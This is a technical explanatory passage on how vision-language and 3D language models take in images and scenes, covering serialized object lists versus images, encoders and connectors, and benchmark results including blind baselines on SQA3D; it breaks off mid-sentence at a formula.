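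The likely reason is that small language models are bad at even simple arithmetic. Of the 98 wrong answers about distance that the researchers examined, 54 came from scenes the detectors had got right. For example, the text gave an object's distance as 4.2 meters, and the model still didn't choose "under 5 m". The researchers therefore had the serializer sort each distance into a band with the same limits as the answer options, so the model only had to find the right line and match it. Replacing the bands with plain numbers removed 83% of the text system's advantage with the 7B model and 71% with the 3B model.

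This could mean that the model was just matching identical phrases, so Xu and Sankar reworded every question and option. The advantage remained, at 7.4 points for the 7B model and 4.1 for the 3B model. A small statistical model trained on the serialized fields had scored 82.5% on the original questions, ahead of the 7B language model, but it dropped to 34.8% on the reworded ones, while the language model stayed at 79.1%. This is a good reason to use a language model here, since people rarely phrase a question the same way twice.

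The researchers also wrote 3,974 questions of types the serializer wasn't designed for, with distance limits at 7 and 22 meters, comparisons between types of object, and counts within a given radius. On these, the 7B text system's score fell to 58.6%, still ahead of the multimodal model's 54.5%. At 3B, the text system scored 50.1% and the multimodal model 49.0%, too close to separate. Giving the 3B text model exact distances instead of distance bands lowered its score to 44.2%, because it couldn't do the arithmetic even though the input contained the information it needed.

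### Smaller readers and equal training

A 1.5B text-only model scored 73.6% on the main test, well above the 61.1% of Moondream, a 1.4B multimodal model. A 0.5B text-only model scored only 51.4%, below Moondream. Moondream is almost three times that size, so the comparison is uneven, but the 0.5B model was clearly too weak for the task. Even with perfect object data, it scored 61.5%, compared with 86.6% for the 1.5B model.

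The detectors were the main limit for the larger language models. The 7B model would have scored 97.0% with perfect object data. In one scene, the question was about the nearest railing, but the detectors had missed it, so the model could not locate it from the object list.

Xu and Sankar then trained both kinds of 3B model on the same 16,000 questions. The text-only model scored 84.0% using the serialized scenes, and the multimodal model scored 84.4% using the images. The difference is within the margin of error, which weakens any general claim that text is the better format. A developer who can train the model can choose a format on other grounds, such as being able to read what the model received.

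Neither system is consistently faster. To answer one question about a frame, the text system takes about 1.19 seconds (0.95 for the detectors and distance estimates and 0.24 for the 7B text model), while the multimodal model takes 1.11. For ten questions about the same frame, the text system takes 3.3 seconds, and the multimodal model takes 3.7 if it keeps the processed image in memory.

Newer multimodal models may also be closing the accuracy gap without extra training. With the Qwen3 family, the text system was 6 points ahead at 4B, but there was no clear difference at 8B.

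### Describing first and reasoning second

Separating seeing from reasoning can also help a model that does both. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this on abstract puzzles that many people treat as a test of reasoning. The solver has to infer a rule from a few example pictures and apply it to a new one.

In the usual method, a multimodal model gets all the pictures at once. In the two-stage method, a model first describes each picture on its own, so the description can't reveal a pattern across pictures. A model then solves the puzzle with the descriptions added. GPT-4o did both stages on Mini-ARC and Bongard-LOGO, and the older LLaVA-1.5 did both on ACRE. Wang, Huang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on a sample of puzzles and classified each failure by its earliest mistake.

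| Puzzle set | Solved, usual method | Solved, two stages | Failures from misreading, usual method | Failures from misreading, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 8.1% | 20.1% | 39 of 44 | 24 of 37 |
| Bongard-LOGO | 62.0% | 73.0% | 32 of 38 | 13 of 27 |
| ACRE | 22.0% | 34.5% | 32 of 38 | 25 of 32 |

With the usual method, 84% to 89% of the failures came from misreading a picture. On ACRE, having GPT-4o write the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 do the reasoning raised the success rate to 82.5%, close to the 93.0% GPT-4o achieved alone. None of the nine failures in that sample came from misreading.

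The counting method makes perception look somewhat worse than it is, because when a model misreads a picture, any reasoning error it would also have made goes uncounted. On Mini-ARC, misreadings fell by 15 with two stages, while reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. As formally defined, the second stage also receives the original images along with the descriptions, so this isn't a test of a text-only solver. The models are also old. Still, the ACRE result is strong evidence that a weak model can reason much better than its scores suggest if a stronger model describes the images for it.

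### Passing vectors instead of words

A vision model computes with vectors and turns the result into words, which a language model then turns back into vectors. In *Latent-Lens*, Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris (2026) skipped the conversion to words. They took the vision model's internal vectors at the last position of its input, just before it would start to answer, and averaged them within the early, middle and late thirds of the network. A small trained network converted the three averages into the format of a text-only model's tokens and put them before the question. They also added a small trained adapter to the text-only model so that it could use these inputs.

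Shahdloo and colleagues paired a tiny vision model (256 million parameters) with a tiny language model (0.5 billion). When the vision model sent vectors to the language model, the pair scored 81.0% on CLEVR and 65.4% on GQA. When it sent text instead, and the language model had a similar adapter, the pair scored 58.3% on CLEVR and 61.8% on GQA. But the vision model had been told to reply with a word or short phrase, and its messages averaged about one word. When the researchers asked it for a sentence or two of relevant evidence, the text version's score rose to 69.5% on CLEVR but fell to 58.2% on GQA.

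So about half of the original gap on CLEVR came from how little the vision model wrote. The remaining 11.5 points may reflect information lost in the text channel, but the vector version had five times as many trained parameters, and its CLEVR score varied by about 8 points between runs. The vectors may also have encoded an answer more than the content of the image. A simple classifier trained on the late-layer average alone picked the right answer 70.1% of the time on CLEVR, compared with 58.6% for the vision model's own written answers.

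Vectors were faster, at 0.8 seconds per answer compared with 2.1 seconds when the vision model wrote a 50-token description, but they are much harder to check. In one example, the question asked how many tiny objects were of certain kinds, and the vision model replied "Metal." Anyone reading the log would spot that mistake in words, but not in three lists of numbers.

### When a report in words is enough

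In the campus study, the text system worked best when its designers knew the kinds of question in advance and could have ordinary code do the calculations. A warehouse robot that only needs the distance to the nearest pallet meets both conditions. If the questions vary, an agent that can query a vision model is a better choice than one with a fixed list.

The detectors also have to detect the particular objects involved reliably, which may require training them for the site. A language model can sometimes work around an uncertain detection, but it can't account for a railing that no program reported.

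Scenes with few objects are probably easier too, although none of these studies varied the number directly. Counting questions were the only kind that required the campus serializer to list every object, which made the text about two and a half times as long. Both trained 3B models also did worst on counting, at around 59%. For a web page, the accessibility tree can supply a list without any detectors, but the list is long if the page is busy.

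For some tasks, no list of labels is adequate. Xu and Sankar mention a study of continuous robot control whose results, in contrast, favor visual input. A gripper closing on an object has to respond to exactly where the surfaces touch, and a short list of labels can't describe that.

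## How do multimodal models feed images to a language model?

A multimodal model converts the image into vectors of the same size as the ones that represent words and puts them into the language model's input sequence, so it doesn't need a written description of the scene. Like a written description, this conversion can lose information. How much it loses depends on how many vectors represent the image and on what the model learned to keep in them.

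### From pixels to tokens

A color image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 numbers, three for each pixel. That is far too many to process as separate tokens, so the model cuts the image into square patches. If each patch is 14 pixels on a side, the image becomes a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, with 588 numbers in each (14 × 14 × 3).

The model multiplies each patch p by a learned matrix E and adds a vector r for the patch's position:

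x_j = E p_j + r_j

Without the position vectors, the next stage would have no way to tell the top left of the picture from the bottom right.

That stage is usually a vision transformer, an encoder that repeatedly updates every patch's vector using the vectors of the other patches. A white patch on its own could be part of a plate or a wall, and the surrounding patches usually show which it is. The encoder outputs one vector per patch, z_1 to z_576.

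Many models then merge each two-by-two block of vectors into one, which leaves 12 by 12, or 144, image tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a common method in which the model joins the four vectors end to end and a small network converts the result to the language model's width. Google's Gemma 3 averages the vectors instead. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels, cuts it into 4,096 patches and averages each block of 16 vectors into one, leaving 256 tokens. Averaging discards the arrangement of patches within a block unless the encoder has already encoded it in the vectors.

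If an agent's 1920×1080 screenshot were squeezed into Gemma 3's square, each token would cover about 120 by 68 pixels of the original screen, enough for a whole button and its label. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model that keeps the image's proportions and uses up to 4,096 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. The same screenshot would take about 2,650 tokens at full size. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the count, so a long record of detailed screenshots uses many tokens. One alternative is to crop and enlarge only the part that matters.

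The vectors can, in principle, hold more data than the image contains. The 336-pixel image has about 2.7 million bits (338,688 numbers of 8 bits each), while 144 vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 9.4 million. So if a detail is missing from the vectors, probably either training did not reward the encoder for keeping it or resizing had already removed it.

Encoders for point clouds and time series follow the same pattern of cutting up the data and turning each piece into a vector.

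### How attention connects patches to words

The operation that mixes the vectors, both in the encoder and in the language model, is attention. The model computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query q, a key k and a value u. It then updates token i with a weighted average of the values:

output_i = Σ_j a_ij u_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

The product q_i · k_j is large when token i's query matches token j's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, keeps the products from getting too large. Exponentiating the scaled products and dividing each result by their sum gives weights that add up to 1.

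In the request "move the red cup to the left of the plate", the query from "cup" can match the keys of the image tokens that cover the cup. Attention then adds their values to the vector for "cup", and later layers can use them to compute a position. This is how a multimodal model grounds words in an image, but the attention formula doesn't guarantee that the weights will be highest for the right tokens.

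*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that the language model generates text as before, except that each next-token probability also depends on the image: P(next token | image vectors, earlier tokens).

In most language models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. When the image comes before the question, as it often does, the image vectors are the same for every question, and only the text tokens' use of them changes. This is why the multimodal model in the campus study could keep a processed frame in memory and answer ten questions about it with little extra computation.

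### How an encoder learns from captions

An encoder needs training before its vectors are useful. The best-known method comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and learns from pictures with captions collected from the web. For each batch of N pairs, training reduces this contrastive loss:

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ) + log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji/τ) ) ]

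Here s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, measured as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A single vector represents each whole image or caption. The matching pair's similarity is s_ii. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates close scores.

The two logarithms are of the probabilities of choosing the right caption for image i from all the captions in the batch and the right image for caption i from all the images. The sum runs over all N pairs, and 1/2N averages the 2N choices. Because of the minus sign, the loss gets smaller as the probabilities of the right choices approach 1.

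Suppose a photo shows a red cup to the left of a plate. The photo's similarity to its own caption is 0.30, compared with 0.20 for "a bowl of soup" and 0.10 for "a dog on a beach". With τ = 0.05, the right caption gets a probability of 87%, and this choice adds only 0.14 to the sum. The encoder could produce these similarities by recognizing a cup and a plate, without encoding which side the cup is on.

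If the batch also contains a caption that says the cup is on the right, with the same similarity of 0.30, the probability of the correct caption falls to 46% and the choice adds 0.77 to the loss. The loss strongly favors an encoder that distinguishes left from right only when the batch contains both captions. The same is true for distinguishing "three cups" from "four cups". But a random batch rarely contains two captions that differ only in a position or a number, and many captions mention neither.

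In *From Perception to Cognition*, a survey of multimodal reasoning, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that early multimodal models were poor at locating objects and capturing fine detail because of this matching of whole images with whole texts. They add that CLIP's training data lacked charts and geometry problems.

However, the loss doesn't force the encoder to discard positions. Multimodal models normally use the separate patch vectors rather than the single vector for the whole image, and patch vectors can preserve local detail that the loss never rewarded. In the geometry experiments by Abdullaeva and colleagues, a simple classifier could recover most of the answers from CLIP's output. Contrastive training explains why an encoder may be unreliable about position and count, but a wrong answer from the complete model can have other causes.

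### Connectors

The encoder's vectors rarely have the width the language model needs, and the model can't initially interpret them. The connector solves both problems. Most connector designs date from 2022 to 2024.

LLaVA, from 2023, used the simplest possible connector, a single matrix:

h_j = W z_j + b

The result h_j enters the language model's sequence as a word's vector would. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer network (MLP), h_j = W₂ g(W₁ z_j), where g is a simple nonlinear function. With either method, every patch vector becomes a token. A language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 8 trillion operations to process 576 image tokens. Merging them into 144 tokens reduces this to about 2 trillion.

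BLIP-2 (2023) and the resampler in DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) use learned queries to shorten the sequence much further. Instead of computing a query from each patch, the connector has a fixed set of query vectors that it learned in training. Each one collects information from all the patches by attention:

h_k = Σ_j a_kj u_j, with k running from 1 to 32 in BLIP-2 and from 1 to 64 in Flamingo

The number of outputs stays the same regardless of image size. But, like a caption written in advance, these 32 vectors are the same for every question and may leave out small details.

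Flamingo also keeps the image out of the text sequence. It inserts new layers between the layers of an existing language model, and in these the text vectors t draw on the image vectors by attention:

t′ = t + tanh(α) · attention(t, image)

The gate α is a learned number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the enlarged model at first produces the same text as the original, and images influence the text only as training changes α. This protects the language model's existing abilities, but the new layers are large.

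The table compares the resources needed for 576 patch vectors of width 1,024 and a language model of width 4,096. The last two rows give the sizes of the original BLIP-2 and the largest Flamingo.

| Connector | Trained parameters | Image tokens in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Single matrix | 4 million | 576 |
| Two-layer MLP | 21 million | 576 |
| Merge four, then two-layer MLP | 34 million | 144 |
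| Learned queries (BLIP-2) | 188 million | 32 |
| Gated cross-attention (Flamingo) | about 10 billion | 0 |

All these are forms of late fusion, because an encoder processes the image before it meets any text. Chameleon, which Meta published in 2024, is an early-fusion model. A separate network first compresses the image to a grid of vectors and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a codebook of 8,192:

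code_j = the k for which ‖z_j − c_k‖ is smallest

A 512×512 image becomes 1,024 code numbers, which the model processes exactly like word tokens. The model can also output these codes to produce images. But 1,024 codes of 13 bits each hold only about 13,300 bits, and replacing each vector with its nearest code permanently discards the difference between them, which badly degrades small print.

A model can also work without an encoder or a codebook. A small projection turns each raw image patch into a token, and the language model itself has to learn to interpret the image. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) names Fuyu (2023) and EVE (2024) as early examples.

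### What models from 2026 use

Most multimodal models with published designs now use simple connectors. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) reports that a model from the Korean company Naver uses a plain linear connector for stability and efficiency. The model card *MoonViT-V2* describes the encoder of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers five models from Google DeepMind, one of which has no encoder.

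| Model | Encoder | From encoder to language model | Encoder during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think (January) | taken from Qwen2.5-VL | one linear layer | trained throughout |
| Gemma 4, four of five sizes (July) | 150 or 550 million parameters | 70 to 1,120 tokens at most, depending on the setting | frozen in pretraining |
| Gemma 4 12B (July) | none | one projection of 48×48-pixel patches, 35 million parameters | – |
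| Kimi K3 (July) | 0.4 billion parameters | merges four, then an MLP | trained from scratch with the language model |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (October) | 1.8 billion parameters | merges four, then an MLP and a linear layer | frozen |

None of them documents using learned queries or Flamingo's gated layers. They disagree most about whether to have an encoder and whether to train it. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling as "encoder-free", but its later Inkling 2 Small has an encoder with 292 million parameters.

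Google's scores don't isolate the effect of the encoder, because the models also differ in size and training. On InfographicVQA, a test with questions about posters full of text and charts, the encoder-free Gemma 4 12B scored 88.4%. The 26B and 31B models, which have encoders, scored 89.3% and 92.0%, and the smaller E4B scored 70.0%. The 12B model's score is about what one would expect from its size.

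### Is a separate encoder necessary?

In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of designs, which isn't possible with published models. They trained every part of every model from scratch on the same data pool and gave each design the same total compute, including any used to train the encoder separately.

The separate training turned out to be unnecessary. An encoder that started from random values and learned together with the language model did as well as encoders trained beforehand by contrastive and other methods. More contrastive training didn't help, even when Brown and colleagues ignored the compute it used. It raised the encoder's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the finished model got no better at answering questions about images. The encoders trained beforehand learned from the same images as the full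 models, though, so one trained on much more data could still have an advantage.

Parameters reserved for images did matter. A vision encoder of the usual kind added 0.4 billion parameters to a language model of 1.7 billion, and Brown and colleagues tried putting the same number elsewhere. These are average scores in percent:

| Where the 0.4 billion parameters went | All image questions | Text and charts in images | Text-only questions |
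|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder | 44.4 | 38.2 | 49.7 |
| Nowhere (no encoder) | 39.0 | 25.2 | 50.7 |
| Wider language model, used by all tokens | 38.6 | 29.3 | 51.3 |
| First eight layers, image tokens only | 45.0 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| Last eight layers, image tokens only | 35.1 | 23.3 | 49.8 |

Making the whole language model bigger didn't help with images. Adding image-only parameters to its first eight layers worked as well as using a separate encoder, and the model could begin answering sooner because no encoder had to run first. The same parameters didn't help when they were added to the last eight layers. Raw image patches apparently need a lot of their own processing early on, but it doesn't have to happen in a separate network.

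The encoder-free design needed about three times as much compute to match the design with an encoder, across models from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* Their encoder-free models also performed worse than those with an encoder at every size tested, but the gap narrowed with scale. They extrapolate that it will close at around 10²² arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of their estimate for training Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model.

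In the largest runs by Brown and colleagues, which used 2.9 × 10²² operations, encoder-free models still trailed those with encoders. This counts against the prediction by Chen and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues averaged over many kinds of material and found that encoder-free models would catch up first on science problems and considerably later on screenshots, printed text and captions. Brown and colleagues tested mainly on photographs, text and charts. They also trained small models for a very long time, which Chen and colleagues estimate delays the point at which encoder-free models catch up. For an agent that works from screenshots, the results of both studies support keeping some parameters for vision alone.

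Chen and colleagues also observed how an encoder-free model learns to use images. Its errors on image tasks fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. During the sharp drop, the share of attention going to image tokens in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 22% to 65%. They attribute this pattern to the fact that training scores only the text the model outputs, so image tokens improve only insofar as text tokens use them. At first the image tokens contain nothing useful, so they get little attention and hardly improve. Once they become slightly useful, their usefulness and the attention they get increase together. Using a trained encoder avoids this slow start.

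### What each training stage teaches

The standard method starts with two separately trained networks, a vision encoder trained on captioned images and a language model trained on text. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical version, based on LLaVA.

In the first stage, only the connector changes. The model receives about 558,000 images and learns to produce their captions, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. The loss is the ordinary one for language models, applied to the caption's tokens:

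L = −Σ_i log P(t_i | image vectors, t_1, …, t_{i−1})

Since everything else is fixed, the connector can reduce this loss only by converting the encoder's vectors into ones that the language model can already use. It can't recover details that the encoder left out.

The second stage, instruction tuning, trains the connector and the language model on 665,000 examples of questions and instructions about images. The loss has the same form but now applies to the answers. The language model learns which parts of an image are relevant to a question and what kind and length of answer people expect. The encoder is still frozen, so it misses the same visual details as before.

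Unfreezing the encoder lets it learn new details. Naver kept HyperCLOVA's encoder trainable so that it could learn Korean visual material. A later training stage can also use higher-resolution images. Brown and colleagues trained their models on 224-pixel images, then switched to 448 pixels for instruction tuning because reading text and charts requires finer detail.

Adding vision to a finished language model may be a mistake. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual approach as introducing images late and in large amounts. Moonshot instead mixed images and text at a constant ratio throughout pretraining. In their own experiments, Brown and colleagues found that models did clearly worse on image questions when they held back images for the first 25% to 75% of training, without reducing the total number.

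### Many image tokens carry nothing

A model that converts an image into 576 tokens may not need them all. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (March 2026), Fan, Tong and colleagues compared the vectors that the connector produced for thousands of photos. About 60% of them varied with the image, while the rest were nearly identical whatever the photo showed.

Fan and colleagues call the varying tokens "alive". Some of the others are "sinks", which receive a lot of attention or have unusually large values but contain nothing specific to the image. The rest are "dead" and receive hardly any attention.

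About 30% of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 7B were dead. Removing them raised the average score over several benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.7, and the score for locating a described object from 54.0 to 57.7. Removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered the average to 50.1. Removing the sinks made no difference.

The language model's own processing of the image was also partly redundant. Fan and colleagues retrained the model so that, inside the language model, text tokens could still attend to image tokens but image tokens couldn't attend to each other. The score on general questions stayed at 58.7, but the score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2, and reading text got slightly worse. The encoder's vectors were apparently good enough for identifying what is in a picture, but locating things required further exchange of information between image regions. This would be expected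 of an encoder trained to match whole images with captions, although the experiment didn't compare encoders.

Feeding the image vectors in at the fifth layer instead of the first raised the average slightly, to 53.3. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding that the early layers were the best place to process images, because the inputs differed. LLaVA's vectors go through a complete encoder before they reach the language model, whereas the models with image-only parameters in the early layers started from raw patches.

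A single token can hold several facts. Fan and colleagues drew small objects that each fit inside one patch. The model recognized only six of them, but for five of those six it also got the color and the number right. When an object's color differed from the background, the model often gave the background's color. The test used 70 images, so it is weak evidence about how often such mistakes happen, but an agent could make the same mistake with a small red cup on a blue table.

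The three kinds of token also appeared in Qwen and InternVL models, but the removal tests used only LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that uses 576 tokens for every image, however simple. A 40% reduction shouldn't be expected from a newer model that has already merged its patches. An average over benchmarks is also a poor guide to how removing tokens would affect a screenshot in which one token covers the only digit that matters.

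### A model that could read the problem but didn't work it out

The language model can give a wrong answer even when the vectors contain everything it needs. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, March 2026) isolated this kind of failure by giving models the same text both as ordinary text and as a picture. The picture contains all of the text, so any difference in the answers comes from how the model handles the picture.

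The largest gap was for Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. The model solved 93.56% of the problems as text and 30.71% as images. When Sun and colleagues had it transcribe each image and then, in a separate call, solve the problem from its own transcript, it scored 94.77%, so misreading the numbers does not explain the gap.

The model's answers averaged 617 characters when it was given text and 32 when it was given images, because it worked through the problem step by step with text but mostly just stated an answer with images.

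Sun and colleagues then collected the model's own correct solutions to the text versions of training problems, paired them with images of those problems, and trained the model to produce the same reasoning from the images. They froze the vision encoder and adjusted only the language model. The score on images rose from 30.71% to 92.72%, but the score on a separate test with real diagrams and photos barely changed. The model had learned to respond to a picture of a problem as it already responded to the text, without learning to see anything new.

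So most of the problem came from how the language model had learned to answer, not from what it could perceive in the image. Instruction tuning is a plausible cause, since questions about images often come with answers of a word or two. But the language model's weights weren't the only source of the problem, because the score still rose to 85.29% when Sun and colleagues froze the language model and trained the encoder instead. An encoder can evidently learn to produce vectors that trigger step-by-step reasoning in an unchanged language model, much as a different prompt might.

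The result also holds only for some models. GPT-5.2 scored 95.83% with text and 96.51% with images, and InternVL3.5-8B scored 95.30% with both. The remedy doesn't always work so well either. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.44% with text and 71.01% with images. Training the model on its own MMLU reasoning reduced the gap to half a point, but mainly because the text score fell to 72.20%, while the image score rose by less than a point.

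Scores also depend on how the images look. Changing the font shifted scores by as much as 38 points, and handwriting lowered them the most. Most models did better with page images from real scientific papers than with the extracted text. Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, scored 53.27% with text and 70.75% with images. Sun and colleagues think this is because training data includes many real documents but few images of plain black text on a white background.

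Pictures of text are a special case because transcription recovers everything in them. In the abstract puzzles that Wang, Huang and colleagues studied, most failures came from misreading. Splitting the work into two calls shows which problem a model has, but works better as a test than as a permanent fix. On GSM8K, it fixed Qwen3-VL-8B's problem but lowered the score of GPT-5.2, which had no problem to begin with, from 96.51% to 68.16%.

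## How are 3D scenes fed to a language model, and does it use them?

A photograph records the direction of each object but not its distance. A cup that appears right beside a plate may be half a meter behind it, which matters to a robot arm. Depth cameras and laser scanners measure this distance, and since 2023 researchers have built multimodal models that take in the resulting 3D data. Researchers later found that many of these models get much of their score from the wording of the questions.

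### From depth readings to a point cloud

A depth camera measures a distance d for every pixel. If a pixel is a columns to the right of the image's center and b rows below it, its position relative to the camera is

x = a·d/f, y = b·d/f, z = d

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500, a pixel 100 columns right of center at a depth of 2 meters belongs to a surface 0.4 meters to the right. To combine frames from a walk around a room, software also needs the camera's position and direction for each frame. An error in either one shifts every point from that frame.

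The combined points form a point cloud, a set of 3D coordinates, usually with colors. Most research in this area uses ScanNet, a collection of 1,513 scans of indoor scenes. Writing out every point as text isn't practical. A typical model samples 40,000 points per room, and their coordinates alone would be 120,000 numbers.

### What the language model receives

The text route lists objects instead of points. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, used such lists to have GPT-4o-mini write test questions. A condensed example, with distances measured from the observer:

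```
bed-1      0 cm, front      height 43 cm    white, wood, made
window-2   103 cm, right    height 154 cm   white, glass, clean
door-3     200 cm, left     height 200 cm   white, wood, closed
```

A scene graph records relations between objects, such as "to the right of chair-2". Huang, Yong and colleagues gave scene graphs to ChatGPT to generate training data for their 3D model, LEO (*An Embodied Generalist Agent in 3D World*, 2023).

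Other designs convert the point cloud into vectors. *3D-LLM* (Hong, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) runs an image encoder on several views of a scene and attaches the resulting vectors to the matching 3D points, along with an encoding of each point's position. It uses an image encoder because the web doesn't have billions of captioned 3D scenes to train a 3D encoder comparable to CLIP. The vectors are similar enough to ordinary image vectors that an existing multimodal model, such as BLIP-2, can take them in through its learned queries.

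*LL3DA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) encodes the points' coordinates, colors, heights and surface directions instead of photographs. Its connector compresses a scene into 32 vectors. Unlike BLIP-2's image queries, the connector has access to the user's question during compression, so it can keep the relevant details. It can also take a click on an object as input, which helps when a room has several similar chairs. LL3DA outputs positions as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each step is about 3 centimeters in a room 8 meters long.

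Object-level designs first run a detector that divides the point cloud into objects. In *Chat-Scene* (2023), each object gets an identifier, a vector for its 3D shape and a vector for its appearance in photographs from several angles. When asked for the trash can nearest a chair, the model can answer "object 23" instead of giving coordinates. Chat-Scene found the described object 55.5% of the time on a standard test, compared with 30.3% for 3D-LLM, which outputs coordinates. The models differ in other ways, but choosing from a list probably takes less training, which matters because 3D datasets have only tens of thousands of examples of this task.

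LEO also uses one token per object. It adjusts the attention between objects according to their relative positions and sizes, and adds an image from the robot's own camera. It can output robot actions as well as text. *Chat-Scene++* (2026), a newer version of Chat-Scene, uses encoders that process the whole scene, so an object's vectors also reflect its surroundings. In all these designs, the language model gets no token for an object the detector misses, such as the railing in the campus study.

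The last group starts from video. Zheng, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Video-3D LLM*, kept ordinary image patches and added the 3D position to each patch's vector:

v′ = v + PE(x, y, z)

The model averages x, y and z over each image patch, and the position encoding (PE) turns the averages into a vector of sines and cosines. Averaging works well when the patch shows a flat wall. But if half the patch shows a cup 1 meter away and the other half a wall 3 meters away, the average is 2 meters, where there is nothing. To save tokens, the researchers pick frames one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most new space. *LLaVA-3D* (2024) adds positions to image patches in a similar way and then merges the patches.

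*GPT4Scene* (2025) describes a model that gets its 3D information as pictures. Software reconstructs a room from video, draws an overhead map of it, and puts matching markers on the objects in the map and the video frames. The markers let the model connect a chair in one frame to the same chair in another.

| Design | What it keeps | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Written list or scene graph | names, positions and any attributes listed | objects that a person or program has separated and labeled |
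| 3D-LLM | appearance and position of points, before compression | several views, ideally with depth and exact camera positions |
| LL3DA | surface shape and color, before compression to 32 vectors | a colored point cloud |
| LEO | shape, relative position and size of each detected object | a colored point cloud and a detector |
| Chat-Scene | shape and appearance of each detected object | a point cloud, a detector and photos with camera positions |
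| Video-3D LLM | image patches with an average position for each | depth and camera position for every frame |
| GPT4Scene | video frames, an overhead map and matching markers | video from which software can reconstruct the room |

### Training a model without the scene

These models are usually tested on SQA3D, where each question comes with a written description of where someone is standing in a room and which way they are facing. To find out how much of the test depends on the room, Ma and colleagues trained blind baselines by fine-tuning the same models on the same questions and answers without any 3D input.

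LEO scored 52.2% with the scene and 50.6% when blind, meaning without it. Blind LEO still beat two 3D models that had the scene, 3D-LLM at 49.6% and Chat-3D v2 at 48.1%. On ScanQA, another set of questions about rooms, blind LEO scored 33.0% and the version with the scene scored 32.3%. Better models did gain from the scene, however. On the first set of questions, Chat-Scene scored 57.2%, six points above its blind version, and GPT4Scene scored 63.3%.

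Many of the questions can be answered without seeing the scene. For example, the answer to "What instrument in front of you is ebony and ivory?" is a piano, whatever the room looks like. General multimodal models take similar shortcuts. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that these models often repeated the same common answer when the images were removed.

Ma and colleagues then built a harder test, Real-3DQA, by filtering SQA3D. They compared LEO, Chat-Scene and 3D-LLM with their blind versions and dropped any question that both versions of at least one model answered correctly. They also dropped questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer from the text alone. This left 1,485 of the 3,519 questions.

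The table gives accuracy in percent on the original and filtered questions, and the results of another test in which the observer turns around.

| Model | SQA3D | Filtered | Rotated, average | Rotated, all four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LLM | 49.6 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 0.1 |
| Chat-3D v2 | 48.1 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| LEO | 52.2 | 19.1 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Chat-Scene | 57.2 | 22.1 | 12.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT4Scene | 63.3 | 36.9 | 18.2 | 0.5 |
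| LEO, blind | 50.6 | 13.6 | – | – |
| Chat-Scene, blind | 51.4 | 14.4 | – | – |

### How much the filtered scores prove

Scores fell by over 60% for four of the models and by 42% for GPT4Scene. Ma and colleagues emphasize the larger figure, but the filter itself causes much of the drop. It removes questions that a model got right and keeps every question that all three models got wrong, so their scores have to fall.

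Suppose a model and its blind version each get half the questions right, independently of each other. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 25. After the filter removes these, the model is right on 25 of the remaining 75, so its score falls from 50% to 33%, even though nothing suggests it was guessing. Filtering with two more models lowers the score further.

GPT4Scene is a fairer test because it wasn't used in the filtering, and its score fell the least. Even this drop is partly due to selection, since questions that several models get right tend to be easy for others too. Chat-3D v2 wasn't used in the filtering either, and its score fell the most, but it is an earlier version of Chat-Scene and probably makes similar mistakes.

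So the size of the drop is weak evidence that the models ignore the scene. The blind scores on the original test are much better evidence, because no selection affects them. On that test, LEO's 3D input added less than two points. The two versions of LEO should almost never both be right on a filtered question, so the 19.1% and the 13.6% come from nearly separate sets of questions. Adding the scene apparently changed many answers, but for the worse almost as often as for the better.

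### Turning the observer around

A model that uses the layout of a room should still answer correctly when the observer turns. Ma and colleagues took questions such as "What is on my right?" and rotated the observer by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The observer's position and the question stayed the same, but the description and the correct answer changed with each rotation. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new versions from lists like the one above, and reviewers corrected or discarded the roughly 5% that were invalid. This left 750 groups of four questions.

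They summarized the results in a Viewpoint Rotation Score. If P_k is the percentage of groups with at least k correct answers, then

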